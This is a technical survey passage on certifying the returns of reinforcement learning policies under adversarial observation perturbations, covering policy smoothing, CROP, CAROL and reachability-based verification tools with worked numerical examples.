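Proofs for image classifiers are simpler because noise is added only once, and an attack shifts its distribution without changing the shape. In an episode, the policy's first action can reveal roughly what noise was drawn, and the attacker can use that to choose the second perturbation. The offsets over the whole episode then no longer follow a shifted normal distribution, so the proof has to merge the perturbations one step at a time.

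### Estimating the probabilities

An analyst has to estimate p from a sample of episodes. Kumar and colleagues run 10,000 noisy episodes for each setting and give their certificates at 95% confidence. If the policy wins all 10,000, the analyst can conclude that p is at least 99.97%, because a policy with a lower p would have less than a 5% chance of winning them all. Even then, the certificate guarantees only a 50% chance of winning when B is 3.4σ, and the guarantee falls quickly as B grows.

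When the return can take more than two values, the analyst applies the bound at every threshold and adds up the results. In Cartpole, the policy earns a point for each step that the pole stays up, for up to 200 steps. The expected return is therefore the sum of the probabilities that the pole is still up at each step. Kumar and colleagues bound each probability separately and divide the 5% chance of error equally among the 200 bounds.

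The certificate accounts for some damage that nobody has observed, which testing with a trained attacker does not. In the earlier example of a car with 20 junctions, the policy looks safe if the attacker never gets the car to the quarry. If 10,000 noisy episodes also miss the quarry, the analyst can conclude only that the noise leads there at most 0.03% of the time. For B = 2σ, the theorem then implies that the car reaches the quarry at most 7.6% of the time under attack. Reaching the quarry loses 1,000 points, so the certified return is 76 points lower than it would be if the analyst assumed there was no quarry.

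### What the noise reveals about the environment

The three-state example shows how the dynamics affect the certificate through the sampled returns. Suppose the policy's reading is a single number, which is 0 in state X before noise is added. In X, the policy plays b if the reading is above 1.28σ and a otherwise. It never plays b there without noise, but the added noise makes it play b one time in ten.

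If b leads permanently to Z, the average return V satisfies V = 0.9(1 + 0.9V) + 0.1 × 0.9, which gives about 5.2. If b leads back to X, the average return is 0.99/(1 − 0.9) = 9.9. Clean episodes of the original policy look the same in both environments, but the difference soon shows up in noisy ones.

For an attacker with B = σ, the certificate is therefore about 2.8 if b leads to Z and about 9.8 if b leads back to X, ignoring sampling error. So policy smoothing still needs information about the dynamics, which it gets from episodes in which the policy makes mistakes.

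The certificate of 2.8 is lower than the exact worst case of about 3.7, which is found by solving the attacker's MDP for the noisy policy with the remaining budget included in the state. In this environment, the attacker does best by spreading its budget over several steps, because the agent often survives the first one. An analyst who has only the returns can't rule out an environment in which the first reading determines the outcome of the whole episode, so the certificate has to cover that case.

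### Results in four environments

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Cartpole, Pong, Freeway and Mountain Car. They shortened Pong to a single round of about 100 steps, with a return of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They ran Freeway for 250 steps on its hard setting. In Mountain Car, a car has up to 999 steps to reach a goal, and the return is 1 if it does. The car's acceleration is continuous, so the unchanged-action argument doesn't apply.

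Kumar and colleagues also attacked ordinary policies that add no noise. To conserve its budget, the attack acts only when it can cause an action that the policy's own network scores well below the best one. In Pong and Cartpole, the ordinary policies' average returns under attack were lower than the certified returns of the noisy policies. The return under attack is an upper bound on the ordinary policy's worst-case return, while the certified return is a lower bound on the noisy policy's. Allowing for sampling error, the noisy policy must therefore have the better worst-case return at those budgets. They do not claim the same for Freeway or Mountain Car.

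In Cartpole, the ordinary policy that saw the last five frames was much easier to attack than the one that saw only the current frame, probably because it had 20 inputs instead of four. The certificates for the noisy versions of both policies were still high enough to be useful.

Attacks on the noisy policies did far less damage than the certificates allow for, perhaps because the attacks were weak. The attacker chooses a perturbation by averaging the network's scores over 128 random draws of noise, but the policy acts on a single draw. A perturbation that works on average can therefore fail on that draw.

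In full games of Pong, which last until one side scores 21 points, the noisy policy's certified returns no longer exceeded the ordinary policy's returns under attack. Kumar and colleagues explain that in the least favourable environment, one perturbation can affect every later reward. In Pong, each round starts almost afresh, so a perturbation in one round has little effect on the next. To do the same damage in every round, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the policy can't tolerate more noise just because the game is longer.

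The statistical method may also be part of the reason the certified scores are low. For full Pong, Kumar and colleagues used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which allows for an error of about 1.4 percentage points at every threshold. Even if a policy won all 10,000 noisy games 21 to 0, its certified score for B = 2σ would be only 3.5. Bounding each threshold separately, as they did for Cartpole, would raise it to about 16.

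### CROP's whole-episode smoothing

Wu and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time, as an alternative to their tree search. The method uses the same kind of noisy policy, but the attacker has a budget of ε at each step. Over H steps, the combined length of the perturbations is at most ε√H, which replaces B.

The certificates cover both the average return and its percentiles. The p-th percentile under attack is at least as high as the p'-th percentile without an attack, where p' = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ). For example, if ε√H equals σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the noisy returns without an attack. A certified median does not protect against rare disasters, since almost half of the episodes could still go very badly.

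The bound on the average subtracts about 0.8 × (ε√H/σ) times the range of possible returns. Wu and colleagues consider it too loose for practical use. For H = 500, the number of steps in their Atari tests, it gives no information once ε exceeds about 6% of σ. Part of this looseness is avoidable, since the formula subtracts 80% of the range when ε√H equals σ, while the bound from Kumar and colleagues implies that the average can fall by at most 38% of the range.

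The percentile bound works for larger attack budgets and, with 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, can certify the median up to about ε = 0.15σ. Beyond that, it relies on a percentile too low to estimate from the sample. In Freeway, the certified medians of RADIAL and both versions of SA-DQN hardly fell when the noise and the attack budget increased together. Three other policies, including one trained with noise, lost most of their return as the noise grew. Most runs finished within three hours, much less time than the longest tree searches took.

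The percentile certificates published by Wu and colleagues should hold even against attackers that adapt during the episode. Their percentile formula is the same as the bound from Kumar and colleagues with B = ε√H, and that bound allows for adaptive attackers. Wu and colleagues' warning that the method does not cover such attackers therefore seems too cautious. They gave it because their proof treats the perturbations as a list fixed in advance.

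*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) proposes another way to certify the average return of a noisy policy. The method bounds how far an attack can shift the probabilities of whole episodes, then uses convex optimisation to find the lowest average return within that bound. It also works for other budgets, such as a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to the readings, and for attacks on a policy's actions.

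They report higher certified returns than Kumar and colleagues for the same kind of budget, and argue that splitting the return into thresholds loses information. But if the probabilities at every threshold are known exactly, no valid method that uses only the distribution of noisy returns can do better than splitting, because a one-step game in which a higher first reading always means a lower return has the worst possible outcome at every threshold at once. Any real improvement must therefore come from using more thresholds or handling sampling error better.

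### Per-step and whole-episode budgets

Kumar and colleagues describe their attacker as more general than those in earlier work because it can choose how much of its budget to use at each step. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, call this attacker weaker than their own, which can change every reading by up to a fixed amount at every step. They also mistakenly describe the perturbations in policy smoothing as random rather than adversarial. The policy adds random noise as a defence, but the attacker still chooses its perturbations to do harm.

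Which attacker is stronger depends on the numerical values. The table compares four attackers over a 200-step episode, with each perturbation measured by its Euclidean length.

| Budget | Largest single perturbation | Steps at which it can use a perturbation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per step | 0.1 | 200 |
| 0.1 per episode | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 per episode | 0.5 | 25 |
| 1.41 per episode | 1.41 | 200 |

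The per-step attacker is stronger than the one with 0.1 per episode and weaker than the one with 1.41 per episode. The per-step attacker and the one with 0.5 per episode can each do some things the other cannot.

To cover an attacker who can change each observation by up to 0.1 over 200 steps, policy smoothing therefore needs a certificate for B = 0.1 × √200, or about 1.41. If σ is 0.2, B/σ is about 7.1. Even if the policy won all 10,000 noisy episodes, its guaranteed chance of winning under attack would be only about 0.01%. Guaranteeing a 50% chance would take a σ of at least 0.41, and the policy would still have to win nearly every noisy episode. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the same guarantee would take a σ of at least 0.92.

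Images make the problem worse. If an attacker can change every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by one brightness level, each perturbation has a length of 0.33, and B is 5.2 over 250 steps. The same 50% guarantee would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.5 on pixels that range from 0 to 1. For their best policies, Zhang and colleagues' per-step certificates cover this attacker in every frame of Pong and Freeway without added noise. Policy smoothing is better suited to an attacker who can tamper with only a few observations or make only very small changes to all of them.

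### The policy and environment that the certificate covers

The guarantee no longer holds if, after testing, an engineer removes the noise to improve the clean return. Kumar and colleagues also train their policies with noise, because a policy trained without noise may perform badly once noise is added.

The policies take several recent frames as input, and the attacker can alter each frame only once, when it first appears. The altered frame then stays in the policy's memory. The certificate does not cover an attacker who can change the frame again while it is in memory.

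The guarantee also applies only to the environment in which the episodes were run. Suppose a car is tested in a simulator with a lay-by beside the bend, but the real road has a wall there. In the simulator, a wrong turn at the bend lowers the return from 10 to 9, so every noisy episode scores at least 9 and the certified return is at least 9 for any attack budget. On the real road, the same turn lowers the return to 3. If noise causes the wrong turn one time in ten, the noisy policy averages 9.3 there without an attack, and an attacker who can force the wrong turn every time lowers the average to 3.

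Testing on a real road would avoid this error but take much longer. For one-round games of Pong, 10,000 noisy episodes take just over an hour on a single graphics card. The same number of one-minute episodes in a real car would take nearly a week of continuous driving, with noise added to the sensors throughout.

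## Certifying returns through a known or learned model of the environment

A policy smoothing certificate has to hold in the least favourable environment that could have produced the noisy returns, so the return it guarantees is low when an attacker can alter every observation. An analyst with a model of the environment can rule out most of those environments. The usual method computes, one step at a time, which states a permitted attack could lead to, and adds up the lowest possible reward at each step. The model may be a set of known equations, as it often is in control engineering, or a neural network fitted to recorded episodes.

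### A control loop with one state variable

Suppose x is a car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane, and that it changes at each step according to

x' = ax + u.

The number a describes what the car does without steering. If a is 1.1, for example, any distance from the centre grows by 10% per step. The policy steers against its reading with u = −0.6(x + e), where e is an error that the attacker chooses between −ε and ε. Putting the two together gives

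x' = (a − 0.6)x − 0.6e.

The false reading changes the action by at most 0.6ε, whatever the value of a. Each step multiplies the car's existing deviation by a − 0.6 and adds at most 0.6ε. If |a − 0.6| is below 1, the largest lasting deviation is 0.6ε/(1 − |a − 0.6|). The last column of the table is for a car that starts in the centre, with a reward of −|x| at each step and γ = 0.9.

| a | Largest change in action | Largest lasting deviation | Worst-case return |
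|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6ε | 1.2ε | −9.8ε |
| 1.3 | 0.6ε | 2ε | −14.6ε |
| 1.6 | 0.6ε | unbounded | −54ε |

For all three cars, the attacker does best by using the full error in the same direction at every step, because this makes every later deviation as large as possible. The returns in the table are therefore exact. When a is 1.6, the car moves another 0.6ε away from the centre at every step. Without an attacker, every car stays in the centre and has a return of 0, so an analyst who had only the policy and these clean episodes could not tell the cars apart.

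### Carrying a set of states forward

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that finding exactly which states can occur is generally intractable for a neural network policy and nonlinear dynamics. Analysts instead compute a larger set guaranteed to contain them. The simplest such set is a box, which gives a lowest and a highest value for each state variable. Passing the box through the policy and the dynamics produces a box for the next step, and repeating this covers the whole episode. Adding up the lowest reward in each box gives a return certificate. A box may include states that no attacker can cause, but these can only make the certificate lower than necessary.

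Interval propagation is a quick way to pass a box through a neural network. The program stores the centre and half-width of each number's range. At each layer, it multiplies the centres by the layer's weight matrix and the half-widths by the absolute values of that matrix's entries. It then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to both ends of each range.

Suppose one neuron subtracts its second input from its first, and both inputs lie between 1 and 3. The output range is then −2 to 2. If the two inputs are always equal, the true output is always 0, but separate ranges do not show that the inputs are equal.

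The same problem arises in the control loop. The policy steers left when the car is too far right, and this correction keeps the deviation small. A program that keeps separate ranges for x and u has to allow for the car being too far right while the policy steers further right. With a = 1.1, the program multiplies the half-width of the range for x by 1.7 at each step instead of 0.5.

| Steps | Exact largest deviation | Bound from separate ranges |
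|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60ε | 0.60ε |
| 2 | 0.90ε | 1.62ε |
| 3 | 1.05ε | 3.35ε |
| 5 | 1.16ε | 11.3ε |
| 10 | 1.20ε | 172ε |

Keeping a formula for the state avoids this. After two steps, x is −0.3e₀ − 0.6e₁, where e₀ and e₁ are the two errors, so the deviation cannot exceed 0.9ε. An exact formula is rarely possible with neural networks, but a program can keep upper and lower bounds on the state that are linear in the starting state and the errors.

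Early methods for neural controllers often produced reachable sets that were far too large, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) extended the approach to handle sensor errors and disturbances, and noted that most earlier work assumed perfect knowledge of the dynamics.

### An aircraft and a rover with faulty readings

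*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) evaluates fixed policies under sensor errors by laying a grid over the possible states. For each grid point, it computes how close to failure the worst permitted errors can bring the system before time runs out. The computation solves a continuous-time version of the attacker's Bellman equation, with the smallest safety margin along the path replacing the sum of rewards.

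Their first example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres from the centreline within 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator and used them to set the attacker's budget. They verified that, from its starting position, the aircraft stays on the runway when the budget covers up to 99.68% of the measured errors. At 99.7%, the original steering formula fails, although other settings of its two constants still work.

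The remaining errors matter because the aircraft uses many images. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors in those images were independent, there would be a 47% chance of at least one error outside the verified budget in 20 seconds. One large error may do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover it.

The second example compares the grid method with NNV, a program that propagates sets of states forward in time. A neural network steers a rover around one obstacle. The rover's position readings may be wrong by up to half a metre in each direction, and its heading reading by up to 0.1 radians. Each method computes a set of starting states that it cannot prove safe, and the table gives the volume of that set in square metres times radians.

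| Time covered | Grid method | NNV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

The ratio grows because NNV puts a new box around the states at every step, and the extra space in each box carries over into the next. This is called the wrapping effect. A more precise setting of NNV lowered the ratio at one second to 2.04, but the number of sets grew exponentially, which made longer times impractical.

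The grid has its own limit. Three state variables with 100 grid values each make a million points, but twelve variables would make 10²⁴.

Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 episodes with random errors from each grid point, using a rover whose policy was simple enough to analyse without loose bounds. These episodes missed many unsafe starting states that the grid method found.

### Tools from 2026

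*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program that keeps linear bounds across time steps. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the set of states and analyses each piece separately. It can also split the set in the middle of an episode, which in two tests with 96 pieces made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set did.

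CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 problems from a 2025 competition for such tools, with episodes of 10 to 50 steps. CORA, the best of the existing tools in the comparison, solved eight. CLIPPER proved the required property in six of the eight problems where it holds, and computed the reachable states in the four where it doesn't. None of the tools solved a quadrotor problem with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking problem with four. But CLIPPER solved an aeroplane problem with 12 variables in 15 seconds, so the number of variables is only part of the difficulty.

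The errors in CLIPPER's equations are disturbances that act directly on the system. To cover false readings, an analyst can first bound how much they can change the policy's action, then treat the effect of that change as a disturbance. In the control loop, this replaces a sensor error of up to ε with a disturbance of up to 0.6ε. An analyst who has the dynamics can therefore use a per-step certificate for continuous actions to help certify a whole episode.

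*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also works backwards, finding states from which the system can reach a goal. In principle, a forward analysis can stop once all its states are among those certain to reach it.

Most of these tools prove that a system stays safe or reaches a goal. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead bound the expected return, for known dynamics and random sensor errors with a known distribution. They look for a function h such that, in every state before the episode ends, the reward plus the expected value of h in the next state is at least the value of h in the current state. Under some technical conditions, the expected return is then at least the value of h in the starting state minus its highest value in any final state. They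 trained neural networks to serve as h on four classic control problems and checked the inequality over the whole state space. The inequality as printed uses the reward for the undisturbed action, so it is correct only if the sensor error does not change the reward at the current step.

Their bound does not cover an attacker who chooses the errors. It would cover one if the inequality held for every permitted reading, with the reward that results from that reading. In the control loop with a = 1.1 and γ = 0.9, the function h(x) = −1.82|x| − 9.82ε satisfies the discounted version of this stronger condition and gives the exact worst-case return. Finding such a function for a walking robot would be much harder.

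### CAROL, which learns the model first

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) trains policies and verifies that they stay safe for a limited number of steps when the dynamics are a neural network. The proof applies to the network, and extending it to the real environment requires a bound on the network's error. CAROL, by Yang and colleagues, includes such a bound when it certifies a policy's return under observation attacks.

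A two-step example with known dynamics illustrates the calculation. The state starts at 1, and the policy's action equals its reading of the state. The reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is the same sum plus random noise that averages zero. Without an attacker, the rewards average 2 and 4, so the expected return is 6. The attacker may shift each reading by up to 0.5.

| | First step | Second step |
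|---|---|---|
| True state | 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Reading, and so the action | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 to 3 |
| Reward | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

Adding the rewards gives a certified range of 4 to 8 for the return. The lower end is the exact worst case, because an attacker who lowers both readings by 0.5 produces rewards of 1.5 and 2.5. The ranges are exact because a lower reading lowers every later number. If the policy's action were minus its reading, the clean return would be 0 and the certified range would be −2 to 2, but the true range would be only −1 to 1. Policies that correct deviations, as most controllers do, are therefore harder to certify this way.

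For a real task, CAROL replaces the known dynamics with a neural network that predicts the next state and the reward:

1. Draw a starting state, along with the random noise for the policy and the model.
2. Widen the range of states by the attacker's budget to get the possible readings.
3. Pass the readings through the policy to get a range of actions.
4. Pass the states and actions through the model to get ranges for the next state and the reward. Widen both by ε_E, a limit on the model's error.
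5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T steps and add up the lowest rewards.
6. Do this for N starting states and average the results.

In the two-step example, a model error of up to 0.1 would widen the certified range to between 3.6 and 8.4.

The method assumes that the size of the noise does not depend on the state or the action. It also finds the worst attack for each draw of the noise separately, although a real attacker cannot foresee the noise. This keeps the lower bound valid but can make it looser, as with CROP's search averaged over random seeds.

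CAROL uses the same calculation during training. It cycles through collecting episodes, updating the model and updating the policy, and it penalises the policy for the gap between its ordinary reward in the model and the certified lower bound. The penalty's weight rises while the gap is above a chosen limit. In all their experiments, Yang and colleagues computed this gap over a single step, so the penalty did not directly account for damage that builds up later. They also state a theorem that training converges to a policy that passes the certification check, but the standard argument they cite does not guarantee this for neural networks.

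### The three terms of the theorem

Yang and colleagues' Theorem 1 links the calculation in the model to the real environment. With probability at least 1−δ,

worst-case return ≥ R̂ − √(V/(δN)) − [1 − (1−δ_E)ᵀ]·C.

R̂ is the average from step 6. The next term allows for sampling error, and V is the variance of the lower bounds from different starts. The term comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average is far from its expected value. With δ = 5% and 25 starts, the number used in the tests, the term subtracts about 0.9 standard deviations.

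The last term accounts for model errors larger than ε_E, which occur with probability at most δ_E at each step. The factor in brackets bounds the probability of at least one such error in T steps, and C bounds how much the calculation can then overstate the return. C depends on the largest model error anywhere and on constants that describe how sharply the rewards, the policy and the model respond to changes in their inputs.

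C can grow exponentially with the number of steps because the proof multiplies the existing error at each step by the product of the constants for the model and the policy. If that product is 0.5, the time-dependent part of C is 16 after 10 steps and 36 after 20. If the product is 2, it is 1,013 after 10 steps and about a million after 20.

The published constant also appears to be too small, because the proof accounts for how an error in the state changes the action but omits its direct effect on the next state. Suppose a policy always plays 0, the reward equals the state, and the model predicts that the state stays the same. In the real environment, the state falls by d at every step. Over ten steps, the model overstates the return by 0 + d + 2d + … + 9d = 45d, while the published C is 9d. Multiplying the model's constant by one plus the policy's constant, instead of by the policy's constant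 alone, gives the correct 45d.

The width of the range of possible returns can replace C if each reward has known limits. Yang and colleagues use this width for discrete environments, although their printed theorem omits the probability factor. In their experiments, they set ε_E so that the model error stays within it 90% of the time. The factor in the last term is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 for 10 steps and 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88 for 20. The guarantee subtracts 65% or 88% of the range of possible returns, which usually makes the bound too low to be useful.

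Even these figures assume that the 90% holds at every step, whatever happened before. If it holds only on average, errors at different steps could fall in different episodes, and the chance of at least one failure in ten steps could be as high as 10 × 10%, or 100%.

For the factor to fall to 5%, the model would have to stay within its error limit 99.5% of the time for 10 steps and 99.995% of the time for 1,000. Choosing a larger ε_E raises the percentage the model achieves, but it also widens every range in the calculation.

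### Results on four simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. They trained with budgets of 0.075 on Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 on the other two, but their main certificates use a budget of 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller. They computed these certificates with CROWN, which is slower and more precise than the interval propagation they used in training.

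CAROL's certified returns were better than those of policies trained with MBPO, the algorithm it builds on. MBPO also learns a model and trains the policy on simulated experience, but it does not penalize sensitivity to attacks. CAROL still could not give a good certificate for Ant at 10 steps or HalfCheetah at 20, which are 1% and 2% of a full 1,000-step episode.

The graphs of certified performance show R̂ divided by the number of steps. They allow for model errors up to ε_E but do not subtract the last two terms of the theorem, so the plotted values are not lower bounds on the real robots' performance at a stated confidence.

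When Yang and colleagues repeated the calculation assuming a perfect model, the certified values rose but the overall pattern changed little, except that Walker2d could be certified for longer. On the other robots, the main obstacle therefore seems to be that the ranges grow too wide.

Results over full episodes under attack look much better. The table shows returns averaged over 100 episodes, without an attack and under the MAD attack at the training budget.

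| Robot | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |

Under the MAD attack, CAROL had the highest return on HalfCheetah and Ant, and SA-PPO had the highest on Hopper and Walker2d. But MAD is a weak test of worst-case return. In the earlier comparison on Ant, MAD lowered an ordinary policy's return to 1,759, while PA-AD lowered it to −2,580 with the same budget. The worst-case returns of the policies in this table could therefore be far below the figures shown.

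Yang and colleagues also compared certified values with returns under MAD from the same starting states. The certified values were always lower, as valid ones must be, but the gap grew with the number of steps. Either the attack was too weak or the certificate was too loose, and Yang and colleagues mention both explanations.

### Model error where an attacker drives the system

The theorem requires the limit on model error to hold for every state and action, including those that occur only under attack. Yang and colleagues fitted the model to 80% of each recorded dataset and measured its error on the other 20%. None of the datasets they describe came from episodes under attack.

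In the three-state example, a model fitted to clean episodes may predict that b has the same effect as a. The model would then have zero error on the test data, and the certified return would be 10, although the true worst-case return is 0.9. The guarantee would be false, whereas the same mistake in an attacker's model would only weaken the attack.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a new policy invalidates an error limit measured under an old one. A model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1+x)u, in the opposite direction. The system is safe while x is at least 0. If the old policy always sets u = −0.1 and x starts at a random value between 0 and 1, then x rises, every run is safe, and the model error over one unit of time stays within 0.31 in 90% of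 runs.

An engineer now designs a policy that should remain safe despite a model error of 0.31. At x = 0, the policy plays u = 0.31, so that the predicted rate minus the error is not negative. But the model's error there is 0.62, twice the measured limit, so the true rate is −0.31 and the system leaves the safe region. An attacker can cause the same problem without changing the policy's network, because a policy that acts on false readings behaves like a different policy.

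*When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which introduced MBPO, measured this effect during training. The model's error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but less so with more data. CAROL's data cover more than the finished policy's usual path because they include episodes from early versions of the policy, and those versions chose actions with some randomness. A budget of 1/255 also keeps the attacked robot close to that path for the first few steps. The measured error limit is more doubtful for larger budgets and longer episodes.

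Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collect new data after each policy update and limit how much the model error can grow between updates. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the states into regions and raises each region's error limit to allow for a change of policy. Either idea might be adapted to attacks, but the analyst would need to know how quickly the model error can grow as an attacker pushes the system away from the recorded states.

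Yang and colleagues tested whether their certificates depend on one particular model. They trained five more models on episodes from random policies and used them to certify the finished policies again. CAROL's certified values were slightly worse but comparable, and still better than those of SA-PPO and RADIAL. This is evidence that CAROL's policies did not merely exploit errors in the model they trained with. It is weaker evidence that the certificates hold under attack, because all five models could be wrong in the same states if none of their training data came from those states.

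A more direct test would be to run trained attackers against the policy in the real simulator and measure the model's error at each step. If the error exceeded ε_E at more than 10% of steps, the assumption behind the certificate would be false. A smaller percentage would support the assumption only for the attackers tested.
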